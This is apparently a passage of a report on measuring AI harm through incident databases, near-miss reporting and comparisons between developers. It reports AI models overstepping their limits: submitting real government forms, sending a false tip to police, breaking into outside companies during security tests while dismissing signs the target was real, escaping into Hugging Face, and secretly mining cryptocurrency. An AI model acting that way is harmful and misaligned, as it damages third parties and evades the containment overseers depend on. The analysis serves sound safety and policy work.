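The pyramid still has some use. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that sites with more low-severity injuries were more likely to have a death later. This supports treating minor events as a warning about the same place and the same kind of work, but it doesn't support a universal ratio of minor to serious events. Similarly, an AI vendor can learn about the risk of losing a database from blocked database deletions, but not from a thousand wrong answers about bills.

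### Near misses in AI testing

Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, is the closest a large AI developer has come so far to publishing a near-miss file. According to Hoefer, the model that submitted the visa applications had instructions to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it instead, once in May and 19 times in August. The department processed none of the applications, which were incomplete, and said the model had not compromised its systems.

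In another episode, a model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

Whether the visa applications were a near miss depends on the definition. They harmed no one and involved no breach, so they were a near miss if an incident requires either. They look like a control incident under the federal guidance, which doesn't require harm. They were probably neither an incident nor a near miss under SB 53. The false tip is closer to an incident under any definition, since police officers had to deal with it.

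The 20 applications also shouldn't count as 20 warnings. The 19 in August probably had one cause, so there were perhaps two events. Anthropic's file is more informative about the safeguards than about how often failures occur, because it describes what stopped each event from becoming worse. The State Department's own processing stopped the visa forms, and the judgement of the police stopped the tip. Precursor analysis would treat these as the last safeguards left, and Anthropic controlled neither. That makes the events more worrying than their consequences suggest, although nobody has published the probabilities needed for a proper calculation.

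Other developers may have had similar events and not published them, so the report is not evidence that Anthropic's models misbehave more than theirs.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank, recommends making such files compulsory. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, including serious near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent's actions back to its owner, and plan repairs that someone would then check. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that come forward.

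Aviation has had a safe harbour for reporting since the 1970s. NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Candid reporting is harder to encourage among AI companies. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what a company knew and when, which is evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. A waiver of fines would not protect a developer from a lawsuit by a company its agent hacked.

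Each of GovAI's reporting proposals would raise the number of recorded events without making any model less safe. Better tracing of agents would make detection more likely, safe harbours would make reporting more likely, and including near misses would lower the reporting threshold. If governments adopt the proposals, the count will jump in the first year, and critics will probably say that AI has become more dangerous. Regulators could prepare for that by publishing two counts for a few years, one under the old definition and one under the new. NHTSA's crash data after June 2025 would be easier to interpret if the agency had done the same.

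## Underreporting in voluntary incident databases

Most AI products are not covered by any reporting law, so a buyer who wants to check a vendor's record will probably search a public incident database. Three are in common use, and nobody is required to report to them. A product's record in all three stays empty until a journalist, a volunteer or a program that scans the news comes across a failure.

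### How the three databases collect entries

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. The database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so its total includes near misses. People submit links, mostly to news articles but also to court filings and social media posts, and human editors decide which become entries. Mengesha and colleagues put the total at 1,460 incidents around May 2026. By then the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in a story when they happen to read one. By mid-November the highest entry number on the database's front page was 1828.

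A single entry in the AI Incident Database can represent almost any amount of harm. Incident 1824 is a romance-scam ring in Taiwan that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, while Incident 1825 is a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall and injured nobody. When a system repeats an earlier failure, editors can file the repeat under the existing entry as a "variant", a category that the database's editorial guide keeps separate from incidents. A product could therefore repeat one failure a thousand times and still have only one recorded incident.

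The OECD collects incidents with software instead of volunteers. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and other news. Around May the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By 10 November the combined total on the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* was about 18,935.

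The hazard category can be very loose. That week's hazards included a forecast that AI would cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and a story about Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The monitor can also count one event twice, because its software looks for related articles only within a rolling four-day window. One entry dated 10 November is about an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health department's website in June. It appeared because the prime minister had just announced a new AI regulator. If the break-in had already made the news, it probably has an older entry as well. Comparisons over long periods have another problem, because the OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a separate method for entries from before November 2024.

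The third database is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Charlie Pownall, a British consultant, ran it alone before it grew into a volunteer project. It also covers public disputes, and automated systems that many people wouldn't call AI. It had more than 850 entries in 2022 and has grown since.

These choices produce very different totals for the same subject. After removing duplicates, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* counts 1,143 OECD incidents involving children, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

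### What gets through

Mengesha and colleagues identify six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI and report it, a record of it must survive, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, 1 in 64 would become an entry.

Some incidents pass the filters more easily than others. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American user may pass all six in a day. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to everyone in certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the bank eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

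What an editor searches for can also change the count. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added from May to July. Reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton, who edits the database, to search back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, the oldest dating from August 2025, and none of them was in the database before his search. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm happens.

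Mengesha and colleagues show that the number of entries can be a poor measure of the amount of harm. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal users in the United States or failed to discourage them. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

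The team then estimated the harm without using the databases. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. From OpenAI's published figures on how often its models responded badly, the team inferred a rate of roughly 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of that year. Applying these figures to everyone in the country who uses a chatbot gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the number of conversations with such signs rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%.

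These estimates rest on the big assumption that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, and the team gives only a 59% probability to its conclusion that use grew while harm per conversation fell. The entries and the estimate also measure different things, since a bad reply rarely leads to a death or a lawsuit. Still, a reader who saw only the 8 and the 77 would have no reason to suspect that chatbots might be getting safer per conversation.

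### The test against California's crash reports

Journalists often read the totals as a trend in harm. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incidents had risen 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and took this as a sign that AI's potential for harm had become clearer. In early 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline credited the finding to a "study". The AI Incident Database now calls itself "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world".

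Abraham and colleagues tested that measure on self-driving cars, one of the few AI products with a good official record for comparison. California requires companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days, with penalties for failing to do so. The researchers compared those reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on autonomous vehicles, month by month, from January 2019 to February 2025.

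The database had between 0 and 4 entries a month, and the state had between 0 and 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, which means that each accounted for only 1.5% of the month-to-month variation in the other. Because news takes time to appear, the team also shifted the series against each other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the database two months behind, and none of the shifts gave a statistically significant result.

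They also sorted every month in each series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated", based on the count and its recent trend. The two series agreed on the phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

The database had no entries in 54% of the months. According to the paper, California had at least one collision in each of those months.

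Cruise suspended its robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The database doesn't show this fall, which was the largest safety-related change in the state's data that year. The database's count was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though that rise could easily be chance.

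#### Two numbers that don't add up

The paper counts 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period has only 74. Its percentages also use 85, since the 15.3% agreement is 13 of 85 months and 54% is 46 of 85. A February 2018 start would give 85 months, so the stated start date may be wrong.

The paper also reports a range of 0 to 22 monthly collisions, but states that every month had at least one. A month without collisions in 2018 would not explain the zero either, even if the series started then, because the paper states that no month in the state's series falls into the phase for months without incidents. The software may have filled a gap in the data with a zero.

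Neither mistake is likely to change the unfavorable conclusion about the database. A correlation of 0.123 would be just as hard to distinguish from zero with 74 months as with 85. The share of empty months could be somewhat different, but only a large difference would matter.

#### Bumps and headlines

A stronger objection is that the two sources count different things. A company must report a scraped bumper to California, but no newspaper will write about one. The database also includes events that California's rule doesn't cover. Some happened in other states, and some involve Tesla's driver-assistance system, which needs a human supervisor. One entry is about a navigation app that reportedly sent drivers towards wildfires, and another is about how Tesla advertised its cars.

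Small numbers would have weakened the correlation even if the database had been an unbiased sample. If California had averaged 10 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and the database had picked up 6% of them at random, the correlation between the two monthly counts would have been only about 0.37. The measured correlation was 0.123, and the top of its 95% range was about 0.34, so the database did worse than a random sample would have, but perhaps not by much.

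Collisions clearly happen in months without entries, and a rise in entries needn't mean a rise in collisions. But given the objection, the test shows little about whether the database misses serious crashes. The database may well include nearly every death that a robotaxi has caused in the United States, because such deaths are big news. Comparing only the crashes that injured someone would be a better test, and the California reports would allow it.

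The objection also makes the result more relevant to most AI products. Robotaxis are new and controversial, and they crash in public. If the news misses most of their collisions, it will miss an even larger share of the wrong answers that an insurance company's chatbot gives in private.

### The case for expert judgement

Abraham and colleagues accept that statistics applied to the database alone cannot recover the real pattern, but argue that people who know the industry can still draw conclusions from the entries, and they show how.

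They first excluded the Tesla incidents and everything outside California. They then assumed that a company will rarely make its cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents should mostly follow the number of miles driven. On that assumption, they found three turning points in the remaining entries: the first Waymo crash in February 2016; Cruise's arrival, marked by an entry from June 2022; and Cruise's exit in October 2023. They did this without looking at company safety reports.

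This shows that the database is a decent guide to who was operating where. It is a much weaker guide to safety, because the method assumes that failure rates don't rise and so can't provide evidence that they didn't. Abraham and colleagues concede that they found changes in deployment, not in risk. They also already knew the industry's history, and they didn't ask a separate panel of experts to repeat the exercise. That would be worth doing, with the panel writing down its conclusions before anyone opens the state's files.

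#### Deepfakes

Their second case has no official record to check against. They analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Raw counts stayed near zero until 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. After adjusting for media attention and for the popularity of deepfake software, measured by GitHub stars, they found that the risk had jumped a year earlier, in March 2022, and had stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

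The jump held up when they varied the settings of their model, and they take this as a sign that the signal is good enough to work with. But the result could still be wrong, because every version uses the same news-based counts and the same kind of proxy for use. The paper links the jump to two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023.

The adjusted risk at the end of the series depends heavily on the star counts. From February to September 2025 the database had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most ever. In a more detailed version of the analysis, the adjusted risk for those months is close to the long-run average because the number of stars had grown so fast. Either deepfake tools had become less harmful per user, or stars had grown faster than use. Abraham and colleagues leave the question open, and their data can't settle it.

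### Drugs, hospitals and airlines

Other fields have relied on voluntary reports for much longer than AI has, and some have measured how much those reports miss.

A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a medicine caused harm can report it to the national regulator. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had checked how many drug reactions are reported to such schemes. The studies identified reactions more thoroughly, for example by following patients closely or reading their medical notes, and then counted how many had been reported to the regulator. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

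Serious drug reactions often go unreported too. In some studies of family doctors, 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, the figure was about 95% even for serious reactions. In studies of a specific drug and a specific serious reaction, it was 85%.

Suppose 100,000 people have taken a drug and nobody has reported a certain reaction. If every case is reported, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 cases per 100,000. If 6% of cases are reported, the bound is 50 per 100,000. The reporting rates in the middle half of the studies give bounds from 17 to 150 per 100,000.

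The 94% figure can't be applied directly to AI. A spectacular AI failure is much more likely to reach a database than a drug reaction is to reach a regulator, because journalists look for such stories. But the drug schemes are better placed to capture ordinary failures. A doctor has medical training, a form to fill in, a patient in the room and, in some countries, a legal duty to report. A customer whose chatbot fails usually has none of these.

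#### When more reports are good news

Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues (2015) studied 5.9 million incident reports made by English hospital staff over one decade to see whether hospitals' reporting rates could show which were safer. About 70% of the reports described events that did no harm, and 0.9% described severe harm or death. Hospitals that reported more incidents had fewer legal claims per bed, but their death rates did not differ significantly and their patients were no more or less satisfied. The researchers concluded that regulators should not use reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety, a practice regulators followed at the time.

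The reporting rate seemed more closely related to the staff's working conditions. It was higher in hospitals where staff said that reports were confidential and that managers told them what happened afterwards, though the correlations were weak.

Differences in reporting rates can put hospitals in the wrong order. If a hospital has 500 mistakes a year and its staff trust the system enough to report 40% of them, it will have 200 reports. A hospital with 1,000 mistakes, where staff fear blame and report only 10%, will have 100 reports despite being less safe. Barnett and Wang's airlines with more minor incidents were also, if anything, safer. That finding rests on few fatal crashes, so luck may have played a part, but it doesn't support the idea that a short list of minor incidents means a safe airline.

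The death rates in Howell's result don't show that high reporters are clearly safer, so a long list of incidents isn't a recommendation either. Vendors who explain away a long list by pointing to their open culture need other evidence of that culture, such as how many of the events their own staff found before a customer did.

Openness has already made one record of AI harm look worse. In the study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many harmful events lay behind each matching entry in the AI Incident Database. The estimated total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries account for nearly all of that increase, and one is OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Google had published no such statement by May 2026, so the total includes no comparable figure for Gemini.

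### Correcting the count

Statisticians have three methods for correcting incomplete counts that suit incident databases. Each requires a different kind of information from outside the database.

#### Late reports

The simplest correction accounts for reports that haven't arrived yet. An analyst measures how long older incidents took to reach the database, works out what share usually arrives within one month, two months and so on, and scales up the recent counts to match. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting.

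Abraham and colleagues fitted a curve to the reporting delays for self-driving car incidents. The curve's median delay is about 17 days, far below the 170-day average, which a few extremely late reports pull up. On the same curve, about 59% of the incidents that will ever be reported appear within 30 days. A month with two entries at that point would therefore end up with about 3.4 (2 ÷ 0.59).

Dividing by 0.59 to correct for reporting delay leaves a month with no entries at 0. So does the team's correction for deepfakes, which multiplied the most recent month's count by up to five. It makes more sense to apply the delay to the upper bound. Thirty days after it ends, an empty month counts for only 0.59 of its real exposure, so the upper bound on its expected number of incidents is 5.1 instead of 3.

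Correcting for reporting delay works only if future delays resemble past ones. The AI Incident Database publishes its reporting lag, so anyone can check, but the lag probably looks shorter than it is because an incident from 2025 that will surface in 2028, for example, isn't in the data yet. Between May and July 2026, editors added a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), the database keeps adding incidents to past years, so even old totals aren't final. The correction also can't account for incidents that nobody will ever report.

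#### Media attention

If journalists write about deepfakes more often in some months than in others, part of the change in the incident count reflects their coverage. An analyst can add a measure of attention to the model and see how much of the change it explains. Abraham and colleagues used the number of Google searches for "deepfake". A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with an 88% rise in incidents, with a wide 95% range from a 15% fall to a fourfold rise.

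It is hard to correct incident counts for public attention because incidents themselves attract attention. In January 2024, faked sexual images of Taylor Swift spread online and prompted many people to search for "deepfake". A model that treats those searches as a source of reporting bias will subtract some of the real harm. Analysts would need a measure of attention that incidents don't affect, such as how much unrelated news there was that week, and nobody seems to have built one for AI.

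The OECD makes a cruder adjustment by dividing the number of incidents and hazards by the number of all AI events in the news. It reports on its front page that this share has fallen even as incidents get more attention. But the share would also fall if the news carried more business stories about AI. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some themes' share of the coverage is shrinking. A theme's share can shrink while the number of its victims rises, if another theme is growing faster.

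Adjusting for media attention can change how strongly a month without entries suggests that few incidents occurred. Having no deepfake entries is stronger evidence in a month when newspapers are covering deepfakes widely than in the middle of an election campaign, when other news may crowd them out. How much stronger depends on the effect of attention on reporting, which the data can't establish.

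#### A reporting probability

The most ambitious method models the probability that an incident is recorded and lets it vary with factors such as the country's language or the kind of harm. The entries alone are not enough to estimate this probability, so the analyst has to take an initial estimate from another source, as Stoner and colleagues did for tuberculosis.

For most AI harms, the best equivalent would be a survey. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for harms that are too common or too private for incident reports, such as non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Suppose a survey of 10,000 people in a country of 50 million finds that 50 were victims of a deepfake last year. That suggests 250,000 victims nationwide. If a database lists 25 victims from that country and year, it recorded about 1 in 10,000 victims.

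If a deepfake app has no entries in the database and the same recording probability applies to its victims, the upper bound on their number is 3 times 10,000, or 30,000. Applying the rule of three without the survey would give an upper bound of 3.

The recording probability for that app could be quite different from the average, and the survey has its own errors. But even a rough survey corrects the bound by a factor of thousands, which analyzing the database entries alone could not do.

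| Correction | What it needs from outside the database | What it does to a zero |
|---|---|---|
| Late reports | Delays from a period whose reports have all arrived | Raises the upper bound for recent months |
| Media attention | A measure of attention that incidents don't affect | Gives a zero less weight when the press is busy elsewhere |
| Reporting probability | A survey, an official register or an audit | Divides the upper bound by the share recorded |

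#### Zeros that look normal

A zero-inflated model assumes that some of the zeros in an incident record come from a separate process, such as nobody watching. It estimates how many by checking whether there are more zeros than a Poisson distribution would produce, so it relies on the missing incidents leaving an excess of zeros. Abraham and colleagues tried such models but didn't adopt them.

For self-driving cars, the share of months with no recorded incidents already matched a Poisson distribution, so there were no excess zeros for a zero-inflated model to detect. The share would also match if the database missed 95% of incidents at random. Such a model can detect reporting that sometimes stops, but not reporting that always misses most incidents.

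#### Where better numbers could come from

One of two new sources that Trout and colleagues suggest is a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme for AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, like the one NASA runs for aviation. It would collect near misses that never make the news, but it would have the same weakness as the drug schemes, because people would still choose what to report.

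Their other proposal is a database that insurers share, combining public incidents with claims from their own customers. Policyholders have a strong reason to report a loss if they want to be paid, and an insurer knows how many customers it has, including those who never claimed. The database would miss harms to people who cannot make a claim, and companies sometimes absorb a loss to keep their premiums down. For the losses it does cover, though, a year with no entries would come with a list of the customers who could have claimed.

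## Comparing AI developers

A buyer can compare AI developers by looking up each one's incidents and preferring the developer with the fewest. In the summer of 2026 the resulting ranking changed every week or so, although the incidents it was based on had already happened.

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into outside systems during hacking exercises built by Irregular, a security-testing firm in Tel Aviv. Anthropic had four incidents, in which an internet connection was open by mistake. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models exploited a real website because the site's name matched that of the fictional target, then found and used credentials for it. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company and changed its internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google's Gemini got into three companies,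 guessing passwords at one and using credentials from a public repository at the other two (Sabin, 2026, *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*).

### What the public could see, and when

The table counts the outside organisations that each developer was publicly known to have broken into through Irregular's tests.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
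|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's escape into Hugging Face, a separate matter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 July | Anthropic's first three incidents | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 August | OpenAI's incident with Irregular | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 August | Meta's incident | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 September | Google's three incidents from May | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

(Anthropic's fourth incident, from January, is missing because the company reported it later than the others, at some point after the end of August.)

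On 30 July, Anthropic had the worst record in Irregular's tests and the other three developers had clean ones. From 5 August, only Google still had a clean record. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) named three companies on 7 August, and The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) named the same three two days later. On 18 September, Google's record went from the best of the four to tied for the worst, although no new break-in had occurred.

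The developers knew much earlier. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and an Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the company had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google's public record therefore stayed clean for about seven weeks after it learned of the hacks. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt the hacks did not require public disclosure. Fischer and Presta say Google told the public only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Meta's case also became public through the press, after insiders spoke to *The Information*.

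To judge on 9 August whether Google had been affected, a careful reader would first have needed to suspect that it was a customer of Irregular, which wasn't obvious. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as clients. Suppose she did suspect it, and thought that any large customer had a 75% chance of being affected and that an affected customer had a 60% chance of having gone public by then. Google's silence should then have lowered her estimate of the chance that Google was affected from 75% to 55%.

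Irregular could have settled whether other developers were affected but would not say, according to *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (Mercer, 2026). In an August blog post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular then wrote that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers". Anyone who took this at face value would have concluded that developers who had made no public comment, including Google, had not been affected.

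### OpenAI's escape into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from one of OpenAI's internal tests by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Models in Irregular's exercises did not need to exploit a flaw because the connection was already open. OpenAI said in its 4 August disclosure that the two matters were separate, and Anthropic also distinguished its own incidents from the escape by OpenAI's agents.

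eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* lists Hugging Face first among three incidents that it treats as one supply-chain problem. That mistake favors OpenAI because it attributes the most serious break-in of the summer to a supplier. A fair table would list the Hugging Face escape separately under OpenAI, with no counterpart at the other three developers.

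The same OpenAI disclosure covers a third episode, the closest that summer to a fair comparison between developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models from two developers internet access during testing, and its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 17 involved the second developer's models. That developer is evidently Anthropic, since it has acknowledged an AISI incident with Claude Mythos 5.

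Here one body ran the tests, watched for incidents and decided what counted as one, so differences in detection and definition largely don't affect the comparison. But OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of runs for either developer. If both had the same number of runs and the events were independent, equal failure rates would produce a split at least as uneven as 17 to 2 about once in 1,400 times. If the developer with 17 events had eight times as many runs, equal failure rates would produce about a 17 to 2 split. Several of the 17 may also have come from the same run, in which case they might not be independent.

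### One fault, four announcements

Irregular says that the public disclosures all refer to the same underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, explains that this matters because four developers independently losing control of four models would be evidence of what models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment points to a problem with managing suppliers.

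Suppose an optimist thinks that a typical developer has a 10% chance in any year of letting a model under test loose on the internet, and a pessimist thinks that the chance is 40%. Independent failures at four developers would be 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256, times as probable on the pessimist's view as on the optimist's. A single fault that affects all four would be only 4 times as probable, so someone who counts it as four independent failures will become far too sure that developers in general can't contain their models.

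Adding up database entries can count the same case more than once. The AI Incident Database gave Meta's case its own number, 1649, on its page for *Muse Spark 1.1*. The OECD's monitor has one entry for Meta alone, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems* (2026), and another that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access by Major* (2026), so a reader who adds up its entries counts Meta twice.

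The discoveries were linked too. Anthropic searched its files because of OpenAI's Hugging Face disclosure, and Irregular told OpenAI about its incident two days after hearing from Anthropic. If Anthropic had not looked, the other three developers might well still have clean records. A developer that runs all its hacking tests in-house has no supplier that could tell it about an incident, so its clean record deserves more suspicion than Google's did in August.

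Still, the phrase "one issue" oversimplifies a little, in a way that suits both the vendor and its customers. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario with an unlucky company name. Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, only one of which involved a name clash. All three scenarios had an open internet connection.

The models' behaviour also contributed to the incidents. Irregular says that in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It later withdrew part of that description after finding that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued the task recklessly. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. The internal research model decided to stop, but when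 Anthropic reran that transcript from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking.

The shared fault gave the four developers' models the same opportunity, so a comparison should be based on how often each model took it. The incident counts of three, three, one and one don't measure that. If two developers had equal exposure, equal failure rates and four incidents between them, the incidents would split three to one or more unevenly 62% of the time.

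Replaying an exercise in simulation with every developer's models could compare the developers much better than their incident records do, because all the models would have the same exposure and the same detector. Anthropic built one such replay, with no solution inside the permitted area, and ran several of its own models through it. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

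### Ten thousand runs without an incident

In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. Suppose another developer's models fail at exactly that rate, its search is just as good, and it has 10,000 similar runs. It should expect 0.21 incidents, and its chance of having none is

e^(−10,000 × 3 / 141,006) = 0.81

Four times out of five, this developer could therefore truthfully report that it had searched its files and found no incidents, even though its models would be no safer than Anthropic's.

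A developer with no incidents would need about 242,000 clean runs to show, at the usual 5% standard, that its models break out less often than Anthropic's. This figure comes from the conditional comparison test, which calculates how likely it is that all three incidents would be Anthropic's if the rates were equal. Few developers are likely to have that many runs. Irregular says that it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, spread over several models.

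This comparison depends on which runs count as "similar." The 141,006 runs are those in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and they don't appear to be limited to Irregular's exercises, where all the incidents happened. If only a tenth of them came from Irregular, the rate within its exercises would be ten times as high, and a developer with 10,000 runs there would have only a 12% chance of a clean record. Irregular's figure of fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations isn't enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

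### Which companies have the most incidents

The largest count by company comes from *Whose Risks Count?*, a November 2026 study that matches AI incidents to risk disclosures. It gathered 9,001 incidents from the three main public databases, from January 2016 to September 2026, and matched 1,901 of them to the filings of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI is not among these companies because it files no such reports. Across all 9,001 incidents, OpenAI is linked to more than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent. Among the companies outside the filings, TikTok, Anthropic and X come next after OpenAI.

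That order is roughly what one would expect if every company's products failed equally often and the best-known companies had the most users and the most reporters watching. Nobody has measured how much of OpenAI's total comes from each factor, so its place near the top is very weak evidence that its models are less safe.

The totals also cover different kinds of business. The study counts incidents from any brand or subsidiary a company owned at the time, so Alphabet's total can include Waymo's crashes. One of the study's examples is a change to Google's search results that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. OpenAI has much less business of that kind. But the study attributes an incident to whoever provided or deployed the finished system, not to the maker of a model inside it. If a small company builds a faulty medical chatbot on Claude, the incident counts against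 the small company. This rule favours developers that sell mainly to other businesses.

Press attention probably affects how many incidents are recorded for a company more than the company's own disclosures do. Of the 1,901 matched incidents, the company involved reported only 33 (1.7%). A lawsuit by a company can also add to its record. The AI Incident Database's page for *Google DeepMind* lists an incident in which a ring allegedly used Gemini to build phishing sites. The incident became public because Google sued the ring, so without the lawsuit the company would have one fewer entry.

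Securities filings can also add incidents to a developer's record. When SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, prepared to sell shares to the public, its filing disclosed that the Grok chatbot had generated sexualised images of people without their consent, including minors. The OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an entry in its monitor, reports that the company had set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses. A private developer with the same problem would not have had to make such a filing.

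### Ratings

Several organisations score AI developers, and some use incident counts. The clearest example is Rankiteo, a commercial rater of cyber risk, which on 22 August gave xAI 665 points out of 1,000, a score it classes as "weak". Its page on xAI shows five incidents with an average impact of −21.25 points, or about 106 points in total. The model is proprietary, and the page shows no adjustment for how much people use xAI's products or how hard anyone looked for incidents. A rival that had the same five incidents but kept them secret would presumably score about 106 points higher. Scores like this can cost developers money, since Rankiteo says that insurers prefer a related score of its own when they set premiums.

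The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded companies in the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index partly on their practices for reporting serious incidents to governments. Grading these practices avoids punishing a company for disclosing incidents, but a company can have an excellent reporting policy and never search its files for incidents.

A more careful example comes from service outages, where the stakes are lower. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026), which covers nine AI providers, warns that more incidents may reflect more open reporting rather than a less reliable service. It combines the outages that vendors announce on their status pages with those that IsDown's own monitoring detects. Monitoring every vendor in the same way from outside solves much of the problem. This works for outages because anyone can check whether a service is up,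 but it does not work for incidents in a developer's tests, because outsiders cannot read the transcripts.

### Developers that have published no search

xAI does not appear to have published any search of its test logs like Anthropic's. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) makes a relevant point about reports from outsiders, however. Social media companies rely heavily on users to report abuse, because other people can see the posts. Conversations with an AI model are mostly private, so third parties have little to report. That is a fair description, and it is also a strong argument for a developer to search its own logs.

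xAI's record is far from empty. WIRED reported on a letter about its safety practices that listed several incidents, including Grok bringing up "white genocide" unprompted. Those happened in public, where outsiders could see them. An agent that broke into a server during a private test would leave no such trail, so xAI's record is informative about what Grok says on a social network and almost silent about containment.

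The developers that disclosed break-ins that summer were all American. The nearest Chinese equivalent was an earlier technical paper by researchers linked to Alibaba about an agent model called ROME. A cloud firewall had flagged odd traffic from their training servers. They matched the alerts to their training logs and found that the model had opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. So at least one Chinese team has looked for such behavior and published what it found. For other Chinese developers, an outsider reading English-language databases can't tell whether a developer never searched or reported privately to its regulator.

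#### Downloadable models

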